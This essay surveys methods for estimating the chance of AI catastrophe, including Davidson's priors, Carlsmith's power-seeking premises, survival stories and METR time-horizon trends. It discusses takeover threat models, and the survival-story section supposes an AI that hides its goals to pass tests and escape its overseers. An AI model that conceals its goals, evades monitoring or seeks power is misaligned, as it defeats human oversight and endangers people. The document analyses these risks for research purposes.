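Somebody who distrusts exact numbers can give a range. If the homeowner thinks the chance of a fire is between 0.1% and 5%, she should buy the $30 alarm, since the whole range is above the 0.03% threshold. If the alarm cost $1,000, the threshold would be 1%, and her range would include values both above and below it. She would then have to learn more about fires or decide on some other basis.

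Narayanan and Kapoor suggest something similar for AI. They want governments to choose policies that fit a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The commenter who asked about restrictions also reasonably asks why the policies shouldn't have to work if the risk is high. Requiring companies to report incidents may be worthwhile at any level of risk, but it might be far too weak a response to a 10% chance of extinction. Governments that adopt only policies that would make sense at negligible risk are basing their decisions on the lowest estimates in the range.

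A range can also show which values within it are more likely. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates gives 1.6% as his best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but he prefers to present a distribution. On that distribution, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. He thinks "means are misleading" when uncertainty about the steps spans several orders of magnitude.

Suppose someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 30%. The average is about 10%, but two of the three possibilities are at or below 1%, so Bates is right that the average poorly describes the most likely situation. Someone who has to decide now whether to accept the risk should still use the average, because it is the chance of disaster given everything she knows. If she can find out which figure is correct before deciding, she can use the full distribution to estimate how much she might gain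 from waiting.

People who give very different numbers may also be answering different questions. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that an asteroid's path doesn't depend on what people do, so astronomers can estimate the risk without considering attempts to deflect it. AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as a normal part of their business. One forecaster may therefore say 2% because she expects governments to act in time, while another says 20% on the assumption that they won't, and the two may not disagree. MIRI's figure of above 90%, for example, applies only if governments don't step in.

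### What the famous stories show

Writers who think a missing explanation is no reason for confidence often cite historical examples. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". In the usual telling, Leo Szilard read about the speech, was annoyed, and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

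Szilard had only part of the answer, so the gap lasted longer than the few days or weeks this suggests. He needed a material whose atoms would release more neutrons than they absorbed, and he didn't know of one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of fission in uranium only at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Rutherford was right that the methods physicists had in 1933 used far more energy than they released. He would also have been right to predict that nobody would get useful power from atoms within five years. His mistake was to speak as if nobody would find another method.

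Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. As far as anyone knows, this was a gloomy remark after a bad season with their gliders, not a considered forecast. The brothers were already flying gliders, so they lacked only part of the method. Lalande's dismissal of balloons is another popular example of this kind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used the Wright story in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with a psychology experiment in which smoke enters a room. People who are alone usually report it, but people sitting with others who ignore the smoke often do nothing. A fire alarm lets everyone react without looking foolish. Yudkowsky argues that no event will do the same for advanced AI, because even the experts may think it is decades away until shortly before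 it arrives. He says that when people don't know how to do something, it feels distant to them whether it is two years away or fifty.

He also cites Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible and built the first reactor three years later. In the best-known version of the story, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said 10%. That was a reasonable answer, because Fermi didn't know whether the step was possible, and 10% was high enough to take seriously.

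The earlier calculation assumed that only 10% of steps two years away have no known method. If the Wrights' experience were typical, that figure would be too low, and a missing method would be weaker evidence against an early date. But a few stories can't show what is typical. Suppose experts say that each of a hundred goals is fifty years away, and four are achieved within five years. Someone who read only about those four could conclude that such forecasts are usually wrong, although the experts were right that the other ninety-six weren't close.

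A list of failures is no better than a list of successes for estimating how often attempts at unsolved problems succeed. Sceptics can cite fusion power and alchemy, for example. Physicists have worked on fusion power since about 1950, and still no commercial fusion plant supplies electricity. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold.

To find the rate, someone would have to list goals before knowing how they turned out, then count both the successes and the failures. A project at AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, came close to this in mathematics. It worked out how long notable conjectures stay open, using conjectures that weren't chosen for their difficulty. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) reports that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

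An open conjecture is a good example of a step nobody knows how to take, and at that rate it has about a 35% chance of being solved by 2100. So success isn't necessarily unlikely just because the method is unknown. But the figure is poor evidence about advanced AI, since building a machine isn't much like proving a theorem. For technology, Davidson suggested that future research list the ambitious inventions people predicted between 1850 and 1920 and count how many were made.

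### Counting the years of failure

The simplest base rate for something that has never happened is zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* says that any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. Starting low may be sensible, but an estimate that starts at exactly zero can never rise, because evidence multiplies the odds. The dinner host multiplied his odds by 3 when he received no message, but if they had started at zero, they would have stayed there.

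The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability even when the record contains only successes or only failures. He considered someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. If she has seen three sunrises, the simple base rate is 100%, but she shouldn't be certain about tomorrow. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so three sunrises out of three become four out of five, or 80%. By the same rule, a goal that people have failed to reach for three years has a one in five chance of being reached in the fourth.

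Davidson, then working for Open Philanthropy, adapted this rule to artificial general intelligence, which he defines as software that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He asks what someone should expect if she went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since heard little except that nobody has succeeded.

Laplace's own rule gives a silly answer. It implies that in 1956 the new field had a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. Davidson therefore lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year, written f. If n years have since passed without success, the chance of success within the next m years is:

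P(success within m years) = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

If f = 1/300, for example, then after 70 years of failure, from 1956 to 2026, the chance of success in the next year has fallen to 1/370, so the chance of another failure is 369/370. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is 370/371, and so on up to 442/443 in the last of the 74 years before 2100. The product of these fractions simplifies to 369/443, so the chance that every year fails is about 83%, and the chance of success by 2100 is about 17%.

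The result depends mostly on f:

| Chance of success in the first year (f) | Years needed for an even chance, as seen from 1956 | Chance of success between 2026 and 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 51% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 6.5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2,999 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 74 million | 74 million | 1 in a million |

One calculator user gave human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance. To get that figure from this formula, the user would have to believe that in 1956 it would have been reasonable to expect the work to take 74 million years.

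The seventy years of failure lower his estimate only slightly. With f = 1/300, someone who thought research was only starting in 2026 would estimate a 20% chance of success by 2100, compared with 17% after seventy failed years. The failures matter far more to an optimist. With f = 1/2, they reduce the chance from 99% to 51%. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is a good reason not to be confident that AI will arrive very soon, but that it can't justify a very low estimate. Anyone with a very low estimate must have thought from the start that the problem was extraordinarily hard.

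A sceptic could start counting failures much earlier, since people have been trying to save themselves work since ancient times. Davidson gives most of those centuries less weight because technology advanced slowly in them. Starting in 5000 BC then adds the equivalent of 139 to 220 years of failure, depending on how he weights them. With f = 1/300, this lowers his estimated probability of success between 2020 and 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%.

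The sceptic could also doubt that the step is possible. Davidson allows for this by starting with a 10% or 20% probability that it is impossible. For that doubt to bring the 17% down to one in a million, she would have to be about 99.9994% sure that nobody can ever build such a system.

### Choosing the first-year chance

Davidson prefers values of f between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He reaches this range by comparing AI with several classes of events. One class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes of scientific research, which took a median of 75 years, but admits that a list of successes is biased. He therefore assumes a 25% chance of success in a century of effort, which corresponds to f = 1/300. Comparing AI with mathematical conjectures gives about 1 in 170, though he considers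 this the least relevant comparison.

Other comparisons set upper limits on f. If only two technologies in history have transformed work and society as much as AI might, f should be below about 1 in 130. A comment below *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* says that the same prior should also work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. To check that his method doesn't predict too many breakthroughs, Davidson supposes that scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and that fewer than one will succeed every two decades, which requires f to be below about 1 in 100.

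He calls all these arguments weak and says that someone could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. This is a serious limitation because the estimate depends heavily on f, as the table shows. Still, changing f from 1/300 to 1/1,000 lowers the estimate only from 17% to 6.5%. The uncertainty about f makes it hard to choose between 5% and 30%, but it doesn't support an estimate as low as one in a million.

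A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, calls the method "useless". The commenter objects that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial", because research doesn't consist of separate attempts that either produce general intelligence or don't. Davidson agrees that the model is unrealistic, but thinks its results depend mainly on how hard the problem seemed at the start. A reader who can't make sense of the chance in 1956 can use the middle column of the table and ask how long a field like this one should expect to need for an even chance of success, which is easier to understand but not much easier to answer.

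The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. So far every year has counted equally, but many more people work on AI now than in the 1950s, and they have far more computing power. If each 1% increase in total research counts as an attempt, a fast-growing field makes many attempts in a short time. With central values for the other inputs, counting calendar years gives a 4% chance of success by 2036, counting research gives 8%, and counting computing power gives 15%.

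Davidson combines these versions, with some weight on impossibility, into an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. He sets the weights by intuition. His low and high estimates are 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100. He also calculated that his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if nobody had succeeded by 2025.

A critic can get much lower numbers for the near future by assuming that several separate problems remain unsolved. Davidson gives an example in which each of three problems has gone unsolved since 1956, even though each had a 50% chance of being solved in its first year. If the problems are independent, the chance that researchers solve all three by 2036 is 0.8%. With five problems, it is 0.03%. Between 2020 and 2120, the chance rises to 22% for three problems and 8% for five. Davidson considers this argument aggressive, but it still leaves a substantial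 chance of success in the long run.

The method's biggest weakness is that it ignores almost everything people know about AI. The person in isolation doesn't know what today's systems can do, how quickly they have improved or what they still lack. Davidson left this out deliberately, and he warns that his probabilities for the next few years may be too high, since anyone who looked at the systems of 2021 could have ruled out immediate success.

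The same omission comes up in a discussion of Chappell's later post, *The basic argument for AI safety*. A commenter started from the view that any given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, and saw little evidence to raise that estimate. (Even 0.1% per decade would add up to about 0.7% by 2100.) Chappell replied in January 2026 that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress. The commenter answered, in effect, that progress on today's systems isn't progress towards superintelligence. Davidson's formula can't settle that disagreement, because it would give the same result whichever of them was right.

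## How does one uncertain step affect the estimate for the whole chain?

Davidson's formula covers only the step to advanced AI. Anyone estimating the chance of catastrophe has to combine that step with the later ones, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did for Open Philanthropy in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that makes plans with a good understanding of how it could gain control over people. He asks what will happen by 2070, and gives each premise a credence on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

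| Premise | Credence | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
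| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His two lowest numbers are for the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expects it to be very hard to give a system exactly the right goals, but perhaps not so hard to stop it from seeking power in the situations it will actually meet. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the defeat of humanity.

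Carlsmith asks readers to treat the total of about 5% as very tentative. When he used low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Bates looked for new estimates of each premise behind this revision but couldn't find any.

The five premises after the one on timing multiply to 7.9%, so the total is always 7.9% of whatever credence the timing premise gets:

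| Chance that people can build such systems by 2070 | Chance of catastrophe by this route |
|---|---|
| 65% | 5.1% |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.01% | about 1 in 127,000 |
| 1 in 79,000 | 1 in a million |

One gap can therefore lower the total estimate to any level above zero, but a very low total requires extreme doubt about that step. If a critic gives the timing premise a 1% probability, her total is still almost 800 times one in a million. At 0.01%, it is about eight times one in a million.

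She also can't assume that the probabilities of the other premises would stay the same. If she thinks such systems are very unlikely by 2070 and they arrive anyway, somebody will probably have made a sudden discovery, and people will have had little time to prepare. She might then put the remaining premises together at 30% instead of 7.9%, which, with 1% for timing, would raise her total from 0.08% to 0.3%. The total still couldn't exceed 1%, because a catastrophe of this kind can't happen unless the systems exist.

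### Steps that stand or fall together

Suppose two guests each have a 50% chance of arriving by seven. The chance that both arrive on time is 25% if their journeys are independent, 50% if they share a car, and zero if they share a babysitter and only one of them can come. The second guest's chance of being on time, given that the first is, can be anything from 0 to 100%. For six steps with a 50% chance each, the joint probability is 1.6% if the steps are independent and 50% if either all of them happen or none do.

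Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to a group of mistakes that people make with such chains. In his description, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), people judge the later steps using their current beliefs, instead of supposing that the earlier steps have happened and updating those beliefs. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the same result. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more steps.

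Yudkowsky's example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver estimated Trump's chances in the late stages from his initial view of the campaign, which would have changed if he had just watched Trump get through the first four.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a candidate is an exceptionally good campaigner. If he is, he has a 95% chance of passing each of six stages, and if he isn't, he has a 20% chance. His average chance at each stage is 57.5%, and raising that to the sixth power gives a 3.6% chance of passing all six. But he would pass all six 74% of the time if he is exceptionally good and almost never if he isn't, so the correct answer is about 37%.

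In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI worries that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflects the format of the argument. Soares says that people trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each step roughly 50%, so a three-step argument will come out near 12.5% and a six-step argument near 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own numbers for a three-premise version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he tried the six-premise version he got 69%, so the longer format lowered his estimate by eight points even though he knew about the problem.

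Carlsmith had anticipated the objection, and his appendix contains the three-premise version. His credences for it (65%, 35% and 20%) again multiply to about 5%. The match is weak evidence, since he was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to be consistent. Bates later gave a similar six-step breakdown to 42 people interested in AI risk and asked them directly for the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that somebody invents human-level AI. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, while the averages for the steps multiplied to 18.7%. The respondents may have adjusted one answer to fit the other, but the difference is much smaller than the fifteenfold gap between Carlsmith and Soares.

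Most of that gap comes from disagreements about the world. Soares thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to kill everyone, so people would rarely get a disaster they could learn from. He doubts they would learn much anyway. Covid-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he predicted that governments still wouldn't end the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith thinks Chernobyl and Three Mile Island are also instructive, since they turned several countries against nuclear power even though they were much smaller disasters. If AI killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centres.

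He did accept part of the criticism, and said he was thinking about raising his fifth premise because a trillion-dollar disaster and a total defeat might tend to occur in the same worlds. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%. (He doesn't say there that this is why he revised his estimate.)

Carlsmith replies that multiplying probabilities is appropriate for some forecasts because they do need many separate things to happen. An example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Where a common cause links the steps, he would make that cause a separate premise, as with the good campaigner. He adds that failing to split a claim into steps can hide how much it requires.

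Kaufman also defends multiplying the estimates for each step. Businesses routinely predict sales by estimating how many people will click on an advertisement, how many of those will fill in a form and how many of those will pay, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final number. Yudkowsky had attacked Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. One obstacle in that estimate was that simulating Kaufman's mind might cost too much. Kaufman gave this little weight because a society that had managed all the earlier steps would probably have cheap and powerful computers. Yudkowsky asks for this kind of revision, though Kaufman admits that it is hard to do well.

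The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy is a good reply to a critic who reaches one in a million by multiplying many moderate doubts, but a poor one to a critic who has a strong reason to give a single step a tiny probability. Even if the steps are correlated, the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely step.

### Routes missing from the list

Other routes to catastrophe can raise the overall estimate, though, because Carlsmith's premises describe only one kind. He notes that somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, and that a system too limited to meet his definition might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

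Counting other routes to catastrophe hardly changes an estimate of 5%, but it can greatly increase a tiny one. The critic who gives the timing premise 0.01% arrives at about 8 in a million. If she thinks all the other routes together have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, her total is about 1,008 in a million. Almost all of that comes from the other routes, so her doubts about advanced AI, however well founded, barely affect it.

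People tend to underestimate what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to show the ways a system can fail. They showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures in the last branch. Another group saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. If they had accounted for the missing causes, they would have put about 47% of failures in the last branch, but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

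Cars have well-known parts, and the subjects had probably heard of ignition trouble before. With AI, the missing branches may include things nobody has thought of, so the error could be larger. People may overestimate the risk if they look at a diagram of ways AI could destroy humanity and forget the ways people could prevent it, or underestimate the risk if they look at a diagram of precautions and forget the ways AI could get around them.

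A long list of alternatives can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that habitually giving each event a middling probability can inflate the overall estimate when any one of many events would be enough. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the overall chance is less than 10%. A writer with a preferred conclusion can push the estimate up by listing more routes or down by listing more steps.

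### Long chains and vague concepts

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, thinks people in his circle have accepted Soares's criticism too easily. When a breakdown like Carlsmith's produces a low number, the method may be biased, or catastrophe may really require several things to happen. For example, a disaster caused by AI and human extinction after it seem to him like two distinct steps. He would give some weight to each explanation.

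His deeper worry is about the concepts the steps rely on. Some economists argue that a tax on land is perfectly efficient because the supply of land is fixed, so the tax can't distort anyone's decisions. Sempere thinks this reasoning seems sound, but says that somebody has to measure what the land is worth, which may introduce inefficiency. Arguments that rely on a concept like "superintelligence" can have similar hidden problems. He agrees that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but he doesn't think we can infer much from this about the systems of the next few decades, whose dangers might first appear in limited and manageable forms.

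He adds that many of the original arguments came from people imagining AI quite unlike the systems companies now train. Some of their concerns, such as a single-minded drive for world domination, may carry over to today's systems and some may not. He also suspects that the arguments he hears are one-sided, because people who think the risk can't possibly be more than one in a million usually work on something else, while those who are worried spend years improving their case.

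Sempere suggests asking whether the concepts are solid enough to support the chain, and what the risk would be if they aren't. Accounting for this uncertainty usually lowers an estimate close to 100% and raises one close to zero, as do the doubts about arguments that Ord and colleagues describe.

Sempere gives Carlsmith's timing premise a probability of about 40% and catastrophe about 10%. His catastrophe estimate is twice Carlsmith's original total, even though he is more doubtful than Carlsmith about timing and wrote to explain why he distrusts high estimates.

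Carlsmith shares some of this unease, and says his scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go." Specific scenarios can be more persuasive than they should be. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. An invasion and a break can't be more probable than a break, with or without an invasion, but the typical estimates were 0.47% for the invasion and the break, and 0.14% for the break alone.

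Detail therefore raised the estimate here, whereas adding steps to a multiple-stage argument usually lowers it. The forecasters were judging the story as a whole, and the invasion gave them a reason for the break. If they had estimated the probability of the invasion and then the probability of the break given the invasion, they would have had to multiply the two, and would probably have noticed the problem. If someone judges an AI scenario both as a whole and step by step and gets very different answers, at least one of the answers is wrong. A vivid account of how people keep AI under control should be checked the same way as one of a takeover.

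### What has to go right

Soares suggests turning the question around and listing what humanity needs in order to survive. It might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community that takes the danger seriously. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares says aren't his own numbers, multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that humanity might not need all three. A mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem, and people might survive even with less than 20 years to prepare.

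Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but in their account one piece of good fortune is enough. They take the argument for catastrophe to have two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. People survive if either is false, which could happen in four ways:

- Technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
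- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failing, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of failing gets 6%, and someone who gives each a 90% chance gets 66%. Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over thousands of years, so the chances of failure should be higher than in a forecast for 2070.

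This is the most promising way to defend a very low estimate, because no single number has to be extreme. If a critic gives each of the four a 97% chance of working and assumes they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.03⁴, or about 0.8 in a million.

One weakness may defeat several safeguards at once. An AI that was good at hiding its goals could pass the tests of its goals, go unnoticed by the people watching for danger, and avoid the kind of early accident that might lead to a ban. Only the technical limits would then remain. If there is a 1% chance of this and a 3% chance that the technical limits fail too, the chance that every safeguard fails this way is about 300 in a million. To keep this contribution to the risk below one in a million, the critic would have to put the chance of the shared weakness below about 1 in 30,000.

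Even if no single safeguard is especially weak, each failure may make the next more likely. Suppose the first safeguard fails 3% of the time. Its failure suggests that people have misunderstood something, so the second then fails 10% of the time, the third 30% and the last 50%. The chance that all four fail is about 1 in 2,200. The critic can be right that each safeguard, considered alone, fails only 3% of the time, and still underestimate the chance that all four fail by a factor of more than 500 by treating the failures as independent.

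Kate Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that one of the four may not be enough. Drawing on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work, she separates a sudden attack by agents with central control from damage that builds up as people put AI into banks, armies and governments. Limits on how powerful AI can become might prevent the attack, but ordinary AI systems could still weaken institutions until some shock made them collapse.

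A ban may also be harder to get in such cases. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh compares the gradual danger with a financial crisis. Banks had reduced their cash reserves for decades, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were few early failures to alarm regulators. After the crisis, central banks began testing how the system would cope with a shock, and she thinks people need similar tests for AI.

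She also notes that each decision to release a slightly better system may add almost nothing to the danger, even if the decisions together add a lot. If each release carried a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe, a company could truthfully call each of its releases very safe, but a thousand independent release decisions would bring a total risk of about 9.5%.

Leonard Dung objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the method will overestimate the risk if the four stories don't cover every way that humanity might survive. He says some worlds where many superhuman AI systems keep growing more powerful don't fit any of the four very well. Carlsmith's list leaves out some routes to catastrophe, so it can underestimate the risk. Someone who applies both lists to the same period with consistent beliefs can therefore treat Carlsmith's result as a minimum and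 the result from the survival stories as a maximum, except that the maximum doesn't include dangers like Vredenburgh's.

### Averaging over possible worlds

So far each step has had a single probability, but people are often unsure what that probability should be. Suppose someone thinks a step is either 90% likely or 0.1% likely, depending on a fact she can't check, and considers both equally plausible. In 2,000 such situations, the step would happen about 900 times in the 1,000 dangerous ones and about once in the 1,000 safe ones. That is 901 out of 2,000, so her credence should be about 45%, even though half of the situations are almost entirely safe.

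Suppose that catastrophe needs three such steps, each depending on a different fact. Only one possible world in eight has all three steps at 90%, and the risk there is 73%. In the other seven, at least one step is at 0.1%, which keeps the risk below 0.1%. The average over all eight is about 9%. This is how Bates concludes that the world is probably low-risk. One low step is enough to make a world safe, so adding uncertain steps increases the share of possible worlds that are safe.

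The effect depends on a separate fact settling each step. If one fact settles all three, such as whether AI tends to do what its makers intend, half of the worlds have a 73% risk and the average rises to about 36%. Bates acknowledges that his results hold only under quite specific assumptions about how the steps fit together.

Bates's figure of 1.6% also depends on how he averages. He simulated many forecasts from his survey answers and took the geometric mean of their odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of forecasts. For the step that is either 90% or 0.1% likely, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 999, and this method gives about 9%, while the ordinary average is 45%. A commenter on the essay objected that someone placing a bet should use the ordinary average, and put it at 9.65% for Bates's simulated forecasts, six times the 1.6%.

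The commenter is right about bets. Suppose a ticket costs $20 and pays $100 if the step happens. With two equally plausible worlds, the ticket is worth about $45 on average, but someone who used the 9% figure would value it at $9 and refuse to buy it. The geometric mean is easier to justify when several people have each given an honest estimate of the same thing and nobody knows whose is best. If one adviser says 90% and another says 0.1%, both could be wrong, and the best estimate may lie between them. Bates's data partly fit this case because they come from a survey, but he uses them to describe the worlds that people might be living in.

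In the discussion, Bates said he only weakly preferred the geometric mean. He wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. He thinks the best early clue would be whether it is easy to make AI pursue the goals people intend, which he says few people have tried to quantify.

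## Does recent progress show that the gap is closing?

People have collected far more data on the step from current systems to advanced AI than on any later step. Davidson deliberately left those data out of his calculation. Today's systems can do many things that the systems of 2021 couldn't. Researchers constantly measure the improvement but disagree about what the measurements mean.

If every improvement on a measured task brings AI systems closer to advanced AI, someone who knows the pace can estimate when it will arrive. But if the systems lack something that the tasks don't test, they could keep improving on those tasks for decades without getting any closer.

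### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the first reading the "first-step fallacy", and Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. Dreyfus, quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), defined it as the claim that researchers have been moving along a continuum towards AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

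Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, adds that calling something a first step assumes that a successful last step will follow. That assumption may be true. A rocket that has risen ten metres is no closer to the moon than a monkey at the top of a ten-metre tree. Engineers can improve the rocket until it reaches the moon, but no one could tell that from its height alone.

Mitchell thinks people misjudge the distance partly because they don't notice how much their own minds do. People find chess hard and walking down a crowded pavement easy, so a machine that wins at chess seems to have done the difficult part. For machines, the order is often reversed. After a program beat the best players of Go, its makers called the board game one of the most challenging domains. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades, which children play, was much harder for AI.

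The "expert systems" of the 1980s show how a missing ability can stay hidden. Engineers asked specialists for the rules they followed and wrote those rules into programs. But the specialists had also been using common sense without noticing, so they never mentioned it, and the programs, which lacked it, failed in unfamiliar situations.

But sceptics have also made mistakes about what machines lack. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, makes fun of Dreyfus for arguing that a robot arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. Engineers have since built robots that play it. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions, along with self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, among technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, and within two years millions of people were talking to chatbots.

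So when the charge of a first-step fallacy is fair, it removes one reason to expect advanced AI soon, but it isn't a reason to think advanced AI won't come.

### What would tell the two readings apart?

A record test score is weak evidence that current methods lead to advanced AI if such a score is likely either way. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that current methods lead to advanced AI and that they lack something essential. She thinks the next system has a 95% chance of beating the record on a coding test in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. If it does, her probability for the first case rises only from 50% to 54%.

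She would learn more from a task that a system with something missing would be very unlikely to complete. Suppose a company lets an AI run a vaguely described software project for several months without help, and she thinks the AI has a 40% chance of succeeding on the first reading and a 4% chance on the second. If it succeeds, her credence in the first reading rises to 91%. If it fails, her credence falls only to 38%, because she thought the AI would probably fail on either reading.

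A good test therefore measures a missing ability that was specified in advance, and is nearly impossible to pass without it. Many tests have been too easy to pass without the ability. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He advised them to use a label like "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something.

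Mitchell argues that high scores on language tests don't show whether a machine understands language. By 2021 machines had outscored people on one "reading comprehension" test and one "language understanding" test, and newspapers reported that computers read better than humans. But the tests covered only narrow versions of those skills, and on many such tests a system could find the right answers through statistical patterns in the questions.

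### How long a task can AI complete?

The most widely used measure of progress today is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which a system should succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI works on it. METR bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks.

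METR's measure is aimed at a specific weakness. Earlier systems could answer hard questions but lost their way in longer jobs, where they had to plan, notice their mistakes and recover from them. On that ability the improvement has been large. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. (METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%.)

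Some people use this trend to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The blog post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies use up the easy gains from training systems by trial and error. It still says the current pace suggests a median of about three years until AGI.

The latest values are hard to interpret, however. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. To find the length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that are long enough for the system to fail. Once a system completes most of the longest tasks, its score depends on a few tasks and on the shape of the curve METR fits to the results. An apparent jump from 16 hours to 30, or an apparent slowdown, could then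 be mostly noise.

Reliability is a second limit. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% reliability but only about one hour for 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had been about one hour for 50% and about 15 minutes for 80%, so the ratio between the two had grown from about 4 to about 14. METR later lowered the 14.5-hour estimate to about 12 hours.

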